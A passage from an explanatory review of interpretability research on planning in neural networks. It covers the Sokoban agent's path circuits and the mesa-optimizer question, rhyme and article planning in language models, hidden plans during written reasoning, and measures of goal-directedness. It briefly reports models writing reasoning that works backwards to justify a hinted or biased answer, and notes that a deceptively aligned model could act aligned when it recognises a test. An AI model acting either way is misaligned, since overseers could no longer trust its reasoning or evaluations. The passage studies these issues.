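The network begins by marking short pieces of path. Kernels applied to the picture of the board activate squares leading away from the box and squares leading towards the target. Other kernels then extend these pieces one square at a time. In the box-down channel, one kernel extends a path downwards from the box, and another extends it upwards from the target, because a box arriving from above must first pass through the squares above the target. Turning kernels pass activity from one direction's channel to another's. They are weaker than the kernels that extend a path in a straight line, so a path tends to turn only when it can't continue straight. Walls and targets contribute negative values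 that stop a path from growing past them.

Both routes are now active, and the down and right channels have similar values at the box's own square. The short-term channels inhibit one another, so a small lead grows. As an invented example, suppose the values are 1.0 for down and 0.9 for right, and in each round a channel's new value is 1.5 times its old value minus the other channel's old value. After one round the values are 0.6 and 0.35, and after two they are 0.55 and −0.075. In the real level, "down" wins because its channel reinforces itself slightly more. When the researchers set the weights between the two channels to zero, both routes stayed active.

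To convert the box's route into moves for the agent, the network copies the route into other channels, shifted to the squares from which the agent will push, and adds a path for the agent to reach those squares. Another group of channels picks out the next move and spreads it across the whole board, where the final layers read it.

In a larger level, a path growing backwards from the target reached a junction and continued straight, because the straight kernels are stronger. It later turned and ran into a wall. The wall square took on a strongly negative value, which the extension kernels spread back along the path just as they spread positive values. This weakened the path as far back as the junction, and the other branch could then grow from there until it met the path coming from the box.

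When the researchers made the negative values at the wall positive, the network planned a route straight through the wall. They then made the same kind of edit in 512 levels, at points where part of a plan had suddenly weakened next to a negative square. The edit prevented the weakening in 85.1% of cases for long-term channels and 48.9% for short-term channels. The researchers attribute the lower figure partly to the competition between directions, which also produces negative values in short-term channels.

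This account also led to a repair. The network learned kernel strengths suited to small boards, so on some large boards its paths fade before they connect, and it fails. To run it on larger boards, the researchers had to replace its final layers, which accept only one size. It could then solve a zigzag level only up to 15×15. Multiplying the weights that maintain and update the plan by 1.2 raised the limit to 25×25, though a factor of 1.4 left the plan stuck in a loop on one 40×40 level. The repair is better evidence for the proposed mechanism than another successful probe would be, because it follows from that mechanism and fixes a failure.

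The mechanism seems to recur across training runs. Four more networks, trained from different random starting weights, also developed path channels and extension kernels, and most showed the same competition between directions. In the main network, this competition appeared after about 19 million moves, less than 1% of the way through training.

### How much of this is search

The candidates are the pieces of path that compete at a square. Taufeeque and colleagues missed them in 2024, perhaps because their probe assigned each square only one direction. The channels can represent several directions at a square at once.

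The extension kernels serve as a transition model, a representation of where each action leads. They encode that a box pushed down will be one square lower. But they don't represent the whole board after a push, and the network plans for each box separately. This matters because much of the difficulty in Sokoban comes from boxes getting in each other's way. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2026), the conference version of the work, describes the kernels as only "part of a learned transition model".

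Competition between channels selects the route. The edit that left both routes active is good causal evidence for this, although it comes from a level built for the test.

Evaluation is the weakest part of the match. A chess engine scores the position at the end of each line it considers. In the Sokoban network, the activity that marks a route also serves as its score. That activity reflects whether the route runs into a wall and how strongly it connects to the target, but not how long it is. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, one of the researchers, had expected something more like a chess engine's scoring. In an early talk, *Understanding Planning in Neural Networks*, he proposed that the network holds candidate plans together with evaluations of them, which probes might detect.

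The researchers showed this with a level in which one route was 13 squares long and the other 7. They wrote both routes into the network's starting activations. When both routes stopped two squares short of the target, the network took the longer one. When the long route stopped three squares short and the short route two, it took the short one. The network apparently takes whichever route connects first, and the strength of the route's activity decides ties. In normal play the shorter route usually connects first, because paths grow one square at a time.

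A procedure can count as search without a separate score. Breadth-first search, a textbook algorithm, explores outwards one step at a time and returns the first route it finds, which is also the shortest. But "value function" is a generous name for what the Sokoban network has. Taufeeque and colleagues call it "sort of a value function" in slides about the work, and the abstract of the conference version doesn't use the term.

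Other parts of the network's behaviour remain untraced. It sometimes pushes one box, then another, then the first again to save distance, and nobody knows how it decides when to switch. Moving the agent by one square or slightly reshaping an obstacle can change the chosen plan for no apparent reason. Paths also tend to grow towards boxes and targets that are within about 10 to 15 squares of each other, instead of in every direction. Twenty-one channels have no label, and some of their activity seems to matter more on difficult levels. Much of how the network coordinates several boxes, a task that a simple route-finder would struggle with, may therefore still be unexplained.

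### Is it a mesa-optimizer?

In 2025, Taufeeque and colleagues presented the network as a mesa-optimizer and said that this settled whether such agents exist. The circuit analysis removes much of the reason for their own earlier caution. The network assembles routes from a local step that works anywhere on the board, and it can retreat from a dead end and try another branch, whereas a multi-step heuristic might recognize a large arrangement of walls and recall a suitable route. Search is now the better description of how the network finds a route for a single box, but it may still use heuristics to choose the order in which it moves the boxes.

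The definition also requires an explicitly represented objective, and the network only partly meets this requirement. It has channels that mark the target squares, and its plans lead to them. But its preference for whichever route connects first is built into the kernels, and researchers have not found a separate representation of this preference that they could read or edit. The preference also differs from the reward, which penalizes every move. This difference is harmless in ordinary levels, and the researchers exposed it only by writing artificial routes into the activations.

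The network is therefore a mesa-optimizer in a limited sense. It searches for a way to get boxes to targets in the current level, and the evidence doesn't suggest that it has an objective beyond that level. The result also falls between the two predictions about what researchers would find inside networks, because the network has a reusable search procedure, but one that is duplicated across layers and mixed with heuristics.

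### Other agents and the distance to language models

This kind of planning may not require the DRC design. Bush and colleagues also report evidence of planning in a Sokoban network with no memory between moves, and in a DRC agent that plays a simplified version of Pac-Man. They leave open whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment. Recurrence seems to make the task easier, though. *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers* (2026) compares Sokoban agents that use roughly the same computation per move. The best recurrent agent had four layers and earned more reward than the best non-recurrent one, which had eight.

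*Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (Simmons-Edler, Badman and Rajan, 2026) studies an agent that forages on a 96×96 grid, where it sees only its surroundings, has to avoid predators, and must remember where it found food. Its training included an extra objective for tracking its own position, but none for predicting the future. Even so, a decoder could use the agent's internal state to predict its position 50 to 100 steps ahead with high accuracy.

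Simmons-Edler and colleagues call this a strong indicator of planning. It is weaker evidence than the Sokoban interventions because an agent that just remembers a good food patch and keeps walking towards it would also be predictable.

*Agentic Transformers Provably Learn to Search via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a theoretical analysis of a simplified transformer that explores a tree of options by taking actions and gets a reward only for the final outcome. Training shapes two attention heads. One suppresses actions the agent has already tried, and the other detects failures and triggers backtracking. Together they perform depth-first search, which follows one branch to its end before trying another. The search also works on deeper trees than those in training. The agent keeps its record of the search in its history of actions and outcomes, whereas the Sokoban network can revise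 a route internally before it moves.

The Sokoban work is weaker evidence of how a language model would plan. The DRC has a place in its activations for every square of the board, so researchers knew where to look for the plan. It has only four possible actions, and researchers could check each predicted move against what the agent did. A language model has no comparable map of the things it might write about, and its goals are harder to specify. Taufeeque and colleagues acknowledge that a transformer might learn a different algorithm.

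The Sokoban network shows that ordinary reward training can assemble the parts of a search procedure without anyone supplying them. This weakens the objection that gradient descent could not build such a procedure because each part is useless alone. The case is also a warning against relying only on probes and behavioural tests. The network represents alternative routes at the same time, which researchers had missed with both methods and found only by examining individual channels and the weights between them.

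They did that work largely by hand, which would be impractical with a language model. In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (October 2026), Du and Chung tested how much of the earlier Sokoban research AI agents could reproduce. They gave a group of six agents a trained network and asked whether it forms internal plans, but withheld the findings of Bush and colleagues and disabled web access. On average, the agents recovered 8.33 of 11 findings, or 75.8%. Other AI research systems given the same task recovered between 6% and 19%.

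The six agents did best at training probes, and worse at working out how the network builds its plans and at changing those plans through interventions. They did not discover that the network plans forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets.

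## Planning ahead in language models

A language model has no board on which researchers could look for a planned route, so many researchers have instead tested whether a model's activations predict words it has not written yet. The activations often do, but this is weak evidence of planning, because the output of a model printing 0, 2, 4, 6 is just as predictable, and the model can continue that sequence without planning ahead.

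*Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning* (2026) treats the predictability of future tokens as a measure of planning. In one task, a Llama model and a Qwen model generated a series of random samples. Their activations predicted nearby tokens much better than distant ones. As more context accumulated, R² for future tokens rose to nearly 0.8 for Llama and almost 1 for Qwen. The models may have become more committed to a plan, but a longer series could also make later tokens easier to predict.

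In *ParaScopes*, Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues (2025) look further ahead, trying to decode what a paragraph will be about from a model's activations just before the paragraph starts. Hanna and Ameisen object that work of this kind equates successful decoding with planning. Under their definition, a planned word must also shape the words that lead up to it. After "The capital of Texas", a model may already represent "Austin", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin" two words later. This would be forward planning but not backward planning, because the model would have written "is" whatever the capital was.

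### Information prepared for later

*Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?* measures how much models rely on pre-caching, or preparing information for later predictions, rather than on breadcrumbs. If ℓⱼ is the error at position j and θᵢ stands for the weights as the model uses them at position i, the training signal is the sum of

∂ℓⱼ/∂θᵢ

over all pairs with i ≤ j. The terms with i = j improve the current prediction, and those with i < j reward pre-caching. The researchers removed the terms with i < j, which they call myopic training. A myopic model can still read its earlier activations, but training never shapes them for later use.

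The first test used an artificial task. At each position the model receives a random number, and it usually has to return that number. Occasionally it must instead add up sin(10x) for the previous ten numbers x. A small transformer can do this well only if it computes each sine when the number arrives and stores the result. With ordinary training, a two-layer transformer learned to do so even when it needed the sum only 1% of the time, although about 90% of the stored values then went unused. Its normalized error was 0.096, compared with 1.10 for a myopic model and 1.26 for a model that always answers zero.

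The result was very different on ordinary text. A GPT-2 model with 124 million weights had an average prediction error of 3.28 after ordinary training and 3.40 after myopic training. A version that could not use earlier positions had an error of 5.33. Earlier context reduced the error by 2.05, and only 0.12 of this, about 6%, depended on pre-caching. The gap between ordinary and myopic training grew with model size in Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion weights.

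The transformer stores sines in advance for a calculation it may have to do. This pre-caching is not yet planning, because the transformer doesn't choose any output in order to bring about a later one.

### The rabbit couplet

The best-known evidence that a language model plans ahead comes from a couplet about a carrot and a rabbit. According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), the researchers set out to show that Claude 3.5 Haiku did not plan. They expected one set of features to favour words that made sense and another to favour words that rhymed, with the two combining only at the end of the line.

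"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" used a kind of transcoder to trace which features led a model to end the second line of a couplet with "rabbit", as a rhyme for "grab it". Important features were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. Features for the sound at the end of "grab it" activated features for two candidate words, "rabbit" and "habit". The "rabbit" features then made the model more likely to write "rabbit" at the end of the line.

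The researchers tested this by changing the features at the line break. When they suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a different line ending in "habit", such as "His hunger was a powerful habit". When they injected "green", it wrote a sensible line that ended in "green" but no longer rhymed. The injection affected the final word only when made at the line break.

The planned word also affected the words before it. In the original line, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit", the "rabbit" features promoted features for comparisons, which are active before phrases such as "like a". Suppressing "rabbit" removed the comparison and produced wording that suited "habit". This backward planning is the part of the experiment that word association cannot easily explain. The association between carrots and rabbits may well explain why "rabbit" was a candidate, but the model then used that candidate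 to choose the words leading up to it.

The researchers injected "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. Some of the new lines led naturally to the injected word. After a first line about moonlight, for example, injecting "rabbit" produced a line about light on the path of a lone white rabbit. In other lines the word fit poorly, as when injecting "green" into a verse about a bot named Claude produced "who tried to be helpful and green". It seems to be easier to make a model write a chosen word than to make it write a line in which the word belongs.

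The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems. In the rest, the model may not have planned ahead, or the transcoder may have missed the features. The two candidate words at the line break resemble the competing routes in the Sokoban network, but the experiment did not establish how the model chose between the words. *What's the plan?* points out that the evidence consists of a few persuasive examples from one closed model, so outsiders cannot reproduce the results.

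Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* describes a later method that translates activations into ordinary text. When applied to the same couplet, the method indicated that the newer Claude Opus 4.6 also plans to end the line with "rabbit". The method decodes activations without intervening on them, so this result does not show how the model uses the plan.

Nainani and Watts (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, applied causal criteria for planning to Gemma-2-2B and found that it improvised on the same poetry task, completing the couplet without a plan.

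### Steering rhymes in 23 open models

*What's the plan?* applies simpler tools to 23 open models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, with 1 to 32 billion weights. The researchers chose ten rhyme sounds and collected 105 first lines for each. They used 85 lines per sound to compute steering vectors between pairs of sounds, then multiplied each vector by 1.5 and added it at a single token.

Steering at the last word of the first line changed the rhyme in all the models. Most models produced the new rhyme about as often as they produced the correct one without steering. For example, after a line ending in "a bird's wing", Gemma2 9B normally continued "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When steered towards words like "night", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

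To find out whether the middle of the second line prepares for the rhyme, the researchers removed the first line and the last word of the second, and had the model complete what was left. If the model tends to complete "And stood for years, enduring every" with "trick" even without the first line, the wording itself makes that rhyme more likely. All the models produced a word with the intended rhyme more often than chance would predict. From this, the researchers concluded that models with as few as 1 billion weights plan implicitly.

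A shared topic could explain part of this result. A first line about fright makes darkness likely in the second, and a line about darkness may well end in "night" whether or not the model planned a rhyme. The steered lines are better evidence because their first line stays the same while the target rhyme changes. Their regeneration rates were close to those of the unsteered lines, which suggests that steering changed how the model prepared for the final word as well as the word itself.

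The preparation may not begin very early. In Gemma2 9B, two attention heads carry most of the rhyme information to the second line. In four couplets, copying the outputs of these heads from a steered run into an unsteered one, at points where the wording diverged, recovered 59 to 93% of the change in the model's preference between the two continuations. The heads attend to the end of the first line throughout the second line, but usually influence word choice only towards its end.

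These models also seem to plan for a sound more than a particular word. When the researchers tried to steer between "light" and "night", the probability of the chosen word changed by at most 20% in Gemma2 9B and 50% in Gemma3 27B. Steering between rhyme sounds worked much better. The researchers suggest that larger models may develop the ability to plan for a specific word, as Claude 3.5 Haiku did.

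### Choosing "an" before "accountant"

Choosing between "a" and "an" gives a cleaner test because the correct article depends on the next word. Hanna and Ameisen gave Qwen-3 models descriptions such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion weights always chose "a". The 4- and 8-billion-weight models did progressively better, and the 14-billion-weight model chose "an" more than 80% of the time when the answer required it.

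In a second task, the models had to complete sentences such as "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there". Those with fewer than 14 billion weights could work out the number but failed to use it when choosing the verb, so they wrote things like "there are 1 dog".

Removing the features for a planned word such as "accountant" made "an" less likely. Multiplying them by five greatly increased the probability of "an" in cases where a model had got it wrong, while boosting random features did not help. Neither removing nor boosting the planned-word features had almost any effect on "a". Since "a" is far more common in English, a model can usually predict it correctly without a plan, but it needs information about the coming word to predict "an".

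A feature for "accountant" might also promote "an" just because the model's output layer represents the two words in similar ways. Hanna and Ameisen tested this by boosting the feature while freezing all the others, so that it could only affect the output directly. This had a much weaker effect and reduced performance as often as it improved it. The plan therefore works partly through other features, including ones that promote "an". The model might also treat "an accountant" as a single phrase, but they think this kind of explanation is much less plausible for "is 1 dog left", where they also found planning.

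*What's the plan?* reports a similar effect in all 23 models. The researchers paired nouns such as "eye" and "heart", gave the model a question that called for one of them, and steered it towards the other at the end of the question. The model then more often wrote the article, "a" or "an", that suited the new noun.

In another experiment, Gemma3 27B answered questions about how many keys are left after some get lost. On one question with the answer 3, steering towards 1 made the model write "is" in 93% of cases and "1" in 58%. When "is" was put into the prompt without steering, the model never answered "1". Steering therefore changed a representation of the answer, not just the verb.

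That question was unusually favourable. Across all the test questions with the answer 3, steering produced "is" in 9.4% of cases and "1" in 9.0%. Steering in the opposite direction changed the verb to "are" in 52.8% of cases but never changed the number to 3. A model can evidently produce a verb without making the number agree with it, so only some of the steered answers look like planning.

### Where models store the rhyme

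In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) studied Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models with up to 70 billion parameters to see whether they use the line break as Claude 3.5 Haiku does.

The first probes, on ordinary text, predicted the token eight positions ahead no better than guessing common tokens. On couplets, where the rhyming word came an average of about eight tokens after the line break, probes at the line break did far better. In the largest model of each family, they also did better than probes on the first words of the second line. This advantage generally grew with model size, rising in Gemma-3 from 0.11 with 1 billion weights to 0.38 with 27 billion.

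Ma and Rui tested whether the models used this information by patching activations, one position at a time, between first lines that differed only in their last word, such as "fright" and "fear". They counted how often the second line then rhymed with the other word.

In every model except Gemma-3-27B, patching the last word often changed the rhyme, while patching the line break had almost no effect. In Gemma-3-27B, patching the last word worked in the early layers, but the effect dropped sharply around layer 30, where patching the line break began to work. The success rate at the line break peaked at 63% in layer 33 (95% confidence interval 48 to 78%), based on only five pairs of lines with 20 samples each. The contrast with other models is clearer. When Ma and Rui patched every layer at the line break, they changed the rhyme in 67% of cases in Gemma-3-27B and at most 7% in any other model.

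They traced the transfer to heads that attend from the line break to the last word. Replacing the outputs of the three heads with the strongest attention had almost no effect, but replacing five changed the rhyme in 46% of cases. In a stricter test, they kept only the changes that passed from the last word through these heads, and the rate rose to 57%, about 90% of the peak. Replacing random sets of heads had no effect, and neither did patching MLPs.

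These five heads show how Gemma-3-27B moves the rhyme information, but they don't show that it prepares for the rhyme. Ma and Rui counted only the final rhymes, and the line break could hold a copy of the last word's sound until the model uses it.

*What's the plan?* reports an experiment that stopped later positions in Gemma-3-27B from attending to the last word, the line break or both. Blocking both badly damaged the model's rhymes. With only one blocked, the model still rhymed well, but its wording prepared for the rhyme less well than when both were available. The line break therefore contributes to backward planning, though the model can partly do without it.

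### Why the results differ

The main couplet experiments changed different things and judged the words before the rhyme in different ways.

| Source | Models | What the researchers changed | Test of the words before the rhyme | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Haiku | A planned word, at the line break | Whether the line changes to suit a new word | The wording changes in several examples |
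| *What’s the plan?* | 23 open models, 1 to 32 billion weights | A rhyme sound, at the last word or line break | Regenerating the last word without the first line | Above chance in every model |
| Hanna and Ameisen | Qwen-3, up to 14 billion weights | Rhyme features, at the end of the first line | Whether the new wording makes the new rhyme more likely | Little backward planning |
| Ma and Rui | Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3, up to 70 billion weights | All activations, at the last word or line break | None | Only Gemma-3-27B relies on the line break |

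Where researchers intervene matters because the last word of the first line is part of the input. Changing its sound from "brick" to "rain" is much like giving the model a different first line, and any model that can rhyme should then produce a different rhyme. The model may use that sound only when it reaches the end of the second line. A different rhyme after this intervention is therefore weak evidence of a plan, unless the earlier words in the second line also change in a way that makes the new rhyme easier to reach.

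Hanna and Ameisen found a circuit in Qwen-3 that produces rhymes largely by attending back to the first line of a couplet. The model does little planning when it starts the second line. Near the end of that line, features that detect an approaching line ending direct the model's attention to the end of the first line, and it copies the rhyme sound from there. When Hanna and Ameisen suppressed the features for the original rhyme and boosted those for another sound, the larger models produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time. The best model produced ordinary rhymes about 60% of the time.

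The researchers then removed the last word from both the original second line and the one written under steering, and had the model finish each line while still steering it towards the new rhyme. The model was about as likely to produce the new rhyme after the original wording as after the new wording. Steering had changed the words in the middle of the line, but the changes did not clearly prepare for the rhyme.

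This appears to contradict *What's the plan?*, which reports backward planning in Qwen models too, but the two tests measure different things. The regeneration test removes all other information about the rhyme, and any result above chance counts as evidence. Hanna and Ameisen keep the first line and the steering, which could produce the rhyme by themselves and hide a small contribution from the wording. Their rule for finding rhyme features also misses many of them. These models most likely prepare a little for a rhyme, often by setting up a short phrase, but rarely build a whole line around it.

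Hanna and Ameisen found some support for this in their largest models. In a minority of couplets, a feature for a particular word became active shortly before the model wrote it. For example, a feature for "night" became active before "in the night". They used such features to steer the opening of 100 children's stories. The models often wrote the chosen word and sometimes built a suitable phrase around it, such as "had a recurring dream". Among coherent outputs that contained the word, larger models adapted the context more often.

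The disagreement over the smallest models is also partly about thresholds. Small Qwen-3 models always wrote "a" in Hanna and Ameisen's task, but *What's the plan?* found that steering changed how often every model it tested wrote "an". The prompts in that experiment began with one example of each article, which may have made "an" easier to choose. A model can have a weak tendency to plan that affects how often it writes "an" across prompts but rarely determines what it writes.

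### Separate mechanisms for separate tasks

Even when a model plans, it does not seem to use a general planning procedure. Hanna and Ameisen found different circuits for choosing articles and for writing rhyming couplets. In Gemma2 9B, the two attention heads that carry rhyme information contribute little when the model answers questions, and a different head seems important for that task. The circuits are similar in that features for a later word activate features that affect the current word, but the model seems to learn these connections separately for each task.

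Hanna and Ameisen suggest that models first learn the kinds of planning that are common and reduce their training error most, which could explain why a model plans in one situation but not in another that looks just as easy. Models constantly have to choose an article but rarely have to complete a couplet. Planning was less successful in their Spanish task, where the model had to choose between "el" and "la" before a noun. The planning features represented the noun in English, which has no grammatical gender, so they did not directly provide the gender the model needed to choose the article.

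Nainani and Watts found similar variation within one kind of task. On short programming problems, Gemma-2-2B switched between planning and improvising from one similar problem to the next, and even between successive tokens.

The pattern fits the view that models use messy heuristics better than the view that they have a single search module. A learned link from "accountant" to "an" counts as planning, but it could be a narrow rule that applies only to articles. The link also doesn't settle whether a planned word like "accountant" amounts to a goal.

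### How much training rewards planning

Language models learn mainly through teacher forcing, which trains them on texts where every next word is already fixed. If a model fails to predict "an" before "accountant", the training text supplies "an" anyway, which makes "accountant" easier to predict. Hanna and Ameisen cite work by Gregor Bachmann and Vaishnavh Nagarajan suggesting that teacher forcing reduces the pressure to plan.

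The benefit of planning can be very small. Suppose a model gives the correct "an" a probability of 20% without planning and 90% with it. The error on that token falls by ln(0.9/0.2), or about 1.5. If one token in a thousand is like this, planning reduces the average error by only 0.0015. A model with limited capacity may have many other uses for that capacity that would reduce the error more.

Teacher forcing also limits which kind of preparation training can reward. Pre-caching can still reduce later errors, but the word a model predicts at one position has no effect on them, because the next position always continues from the text's own word. Next-token training therefore never directly rewards choosing a word because it makes a later one possible. However, the people who wrote the text made such choices, and representing their likely plan can help a model predict their words.

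Ordinary next-token training seems able to teach a model to represent later steps when the task requires it. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) compares path-finding tasks with text generated from an artificial grammar. On the grammar, a model's early computation carried steadily less information about tokens further ahead. On longer path-finding problems, that information stayed comparatively high, both in models trained to predict one token and in models trained to predict several at once. These measurements don't show whether the models used the information.

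In on-policy reinforcement learning, a model learns from text it has written. If it starts a line that cannot end in a rhyme, it has to continue from there and may lose reward. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that such models may therefore face more pressure to plan. None of the couplet experiments isolates this effect.

Comparisons between base models and instruction-tuned ones, which developers have trained further to follow requests, give only indirect evidence about how reinforcement learning affects planning. In *What's the plan?*, instruction-tuned models generally scored higher on measures of planning, but they also rhymed better, and the two kinds of score rise together. Nainani and Watts found that instruction tuning refined planning that Gemma-2-2B's base version already had. *ParaScopes* cites a finding that reinforcement learning from human feedback changes how models represent future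 information, which makes their text more structured. These results fit the idea that later training strengthens planning, but they don't show that reinforcement learning is the cause, because instruction tuning can involve several methods.

### Hidden plans and written reasoning

Reasoning models can write out a plan before they answer. *What's the plan?* calls planning explicit when the plan is part of the model's output and implicit when it exists only in the activations. A model that writes "first count the digits, then check whether the total is even" is planning explicitly, and it may need to keep very little of the plan in its activations.

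In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) looked for hidden plans during written reasoning. They studied Qwen3-32B in its thinking mode and a 7-billion-weight model that they trained by reinforcement learning to reason about the experiment's tasks. The twelve tasks ranged from general knowledge to mathematics. They trained a small network to use the model's activations at each point in the reasoning to predict the final answer, the next eight tokens and the total length of the reasoning.

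In one task, the models had to decide whether a digit appears an even or odd number of times in a list. Without written reasoning, they did little better than chance. When they reasoned in writing, the probe gave the correct answer a probability of only about 51% just before the last digit. Once the models had counted that digit, the probability rose to 97% in the specially trained model and 94% in Qwen3-32B. On a task about finding paths in a graph, the answer likewise became readable only after the written reasoning had completed a path or a cycle.

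The models' early activations could sometimes be used to predict the answers to general-knowledge questions, but these predictions were less accurate than the answers the models gave when they skipped the reasoning. Xu and colleagues conclude that the early signal is a rough estimate rather than the result of reasoning already done internally. It is still useful for deciding when written reasoning is unnecessary. With a strict threshold, Qwen3-32B could skip written reasoning on 16.2% of common-sense questions and none of the digit-counting problems, and its average accuracy across all tasks fell by only 0.03 percentage points.

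Other signs of a long plan had simpler explanations. The model's activations predicted the length of its reasoning well in digit counting, where that length depends mostly on the length of the list in the input. They predicted it poorly in the graph task, where it depends on a path the model has yet to find. The specially trained model's next few tokens were fairly predictable, but tokens further ahead were predictable mainly in tasks where the reasoning follows a fixed pattern.

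These results are good evidence against the idea that the models work out the answer in advance and then write reasoning for show, at least on problems that require many steps. They are weaker evidence against planning in general. Someone who decides to count every digit has a plan without knowing whether the total will be odd or even. A plan could also take a form that the probe cannot detect.

Reinforcement learning had rewarded the specially trained model for correct answers, yet its answers did not become readable much earlier on multi-step problems. This is compatible with the suggestion that reinforcement learning encourages planning. If a model can earn the reward by writing out intermediate steps, training puts little pressure on it to learn to do the same work within its activations.

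Written reasoning can also follow a hidden target. *What’s the plan?* cites research in which experimenters biased models towards a wrong answer, and the models often wrote explanations that justified it. Anthropic describes a related case in which Claude, given a hard mathematics problem and a hint about the answer, sometimes worked backwards from the hint to find intermediate steps that led to it. The answer shaped the words before it, as "rabbit" did in the couplet, although here the target came from the prompt. A person who read only the written steps could mistake them for an ordinary derivation.

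## Identifying a model's goals, and whose goals they are

When Claude 3.5 Haiku plans to end a line with "rabbit", the plan lasts for one line. The goals that worry safety researchers last much longer. A model with such a goal would pursue the same outcome in many situations, making a new plan for each. A model can also plan often without such a goal, because each plan may serve only the current prompt. To identify a goal, researchers therefore have to show that many different plans serve the same outcome and that the prompts alone do not explain why.

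A goal found inside a language model may belong only to a character the model is writing. To write a villain's lines, for example, the model has to represent what the villain wants, and a tool that looks for goals can find that representation.

### Scoring behaviour against a goal

One approach is to ask how well a goal predicts what a system does. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) measures this with maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). The measure is based on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we are justified in attributing goals to a system when this helps us predict its behaviour.

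Suppose a utility function U assigns a value to every outcome. An agent could pursue U well or badly, so the measure considers imaginary agents at every level of competence, each behaving as randomly as that level allows. For a single decision, the imaginary agent with parameter β chooses option d in situation s with probability

π_β(d | s) = exp(β·U(d, s)) / Σ exp(β·U(d′, s)),

where U(d, s) is the expected utility of d and the sum runs over all the options d′. If β is zero the choice is random, and if β is large the agent nearly always takes the best option. MEG uses the β that best predicts the real agent, and compares that prediction with a random guess among the n options:

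MEG = max_β E[log π_β(d | s) − log(1/n)].

The average E is over what the real agent does. With several decisions, the terms add up.

In MacDermott and colleagues' example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or right and goes towards it 80% of the time. Cheese is worth +1 and no cheese −1. The best prediction has β = log 2, which gives the two options probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. Its average log-probability is −0.50, compared with −0.69 for a coin toss, so the mouse's MEG is 0.19. A mouse that always gets the cheese scores the maximum of 0.69, and so does one that always runs away from it, because MEG measures how unlikely the result is to be an accident, in either direction.

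If the utility function is unknown, a researcher can search a class of utility functions for the one with the highest score. MacDermott and colleagues tried this on agents that acted optimally for their reward in a small grid world, and made the task easier by enlarging the goal region. The score for the true reward fell, since success at an easy task is weaker evidence of a goal. The highest score over all utility functions stayed high because the agents always went to the nearest goal squares, and a narrower goal covering only those squares predicted their behaviour better than the true reward did.

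The measure also cannot distinguish a final goal from a step towards it. If an agent's actions can affect next week only through their effects on tomorrow, the agent scores at least as high for some goal about tomorrow as for any goal about next week. MacDermott and colleagues point out that this lets an observer find evidence of a goal without looking far ahead. But whether tomorrow's result is the agent's final goal matters a great deal for safety.

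### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compare two kinds of description. A "device" follows a rule that maps inputs to outputs, while an "agent" chooses outputs that serve some goal. If both descriptions are equally likely at the start, Bayes' rule gives

P(agent | behaviour) = P(behaviour | agent) / [P(behaviour | agent) + P(behaviour | device)].

They tested this on an object moving around a grid with four coloured balloons. The device descriptions were tables that gave the object's next move based on its last move and whatever was directly in front of it. In the agent descriptions, the object was heading for one of the balloons and sometimes made mistakes. When the object went straight to the magenta balloon, the agent description made its path about 940 times more probable than the device description did. When it ran in circles, the device description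 made its path hundreds of millions of times more probable than the agent description did. An object that took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away still counted as an agent, because the device description explained its path even less well.

Whether an object counts as an agent depends on which goals the observer considers. One object headed for the magenta balloon and then turned towards the green one. It clearly counted as an agent if the observer allowed goals to change, but otherwise the device description fitted better.

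A good score as an agent is also weak evidence about a system's mechanism. Orseau and colleagues cite the policy network in AlphaGo, which plays well without any tree search. Describing it mechanically takes a huge list of weights, while "it wants to win at the game of go" is short and predicts a lot. Both measures assess how useful it is to describe a system as having a goal. They estimate what Hubinger and colleagues call a behavioural objective, and even a bottle cap has one in this sense.

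### Limited ability and rival goals

An agent can fail because it lacks the goal or because it lacks the ability. Suppose a mouse always follows its nose, but its nose is right only 60% of the time. An observer who compares its moves with the cheese's true position gets a MEG of 0.02, almost the same as for a mouse that wanders at random. An observer who knows what the mouse smelled gets 0.69, the maximum. The same behaviour can therefore get very different scores, depending on what the observer assumes the mouse knew. In 2025, Tom Everitt and colleagues proposed a measure that takes ability into account, and found that goal-directedness in language models was measurably distinct from performance.

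A harder problem is that two goals can explain the same behaviour. The corner-seeking maze agent's behaviour in training fitted "reach the cheese" and "reach the corner" equally well. Testing a model in new situations can distinguish two such goals, but only if someone thinks of both. Deceptive alignment would make this harder, since a deceptively aligned model would behave like an aligned one whenever it recognized a test.

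Any system that always gives the same output for the same input is perfectly goal-directed towards its own outputs if the class of utility functions is flexible enough. MacDermott and colleagues therefore think that measuring a language model's goal-directedness with respect to the text it writes would not be very informative. They suggest that looking inside the network could help determine which outcomes it pursues, and whether it would still pursue them in new situations.

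### A language model in a grid world

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) combined behavioural tests with probes. GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, had to move through mazes to a goal square. Before every move, the model received the whole maze as text, with one token per square, so it didn't need to explore or remember anything.

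The model chose an optimal move 97.3% of the time in 7×7 mazes and 78.7% in 15×15 mazes. It also did worse with more walls. Rotating or mirroring a maze, or swapping the start and the goal, made no statistically significant difference. Its choices therefore seem to depend on the structure of the task rather than on a habit such as moving to the right.

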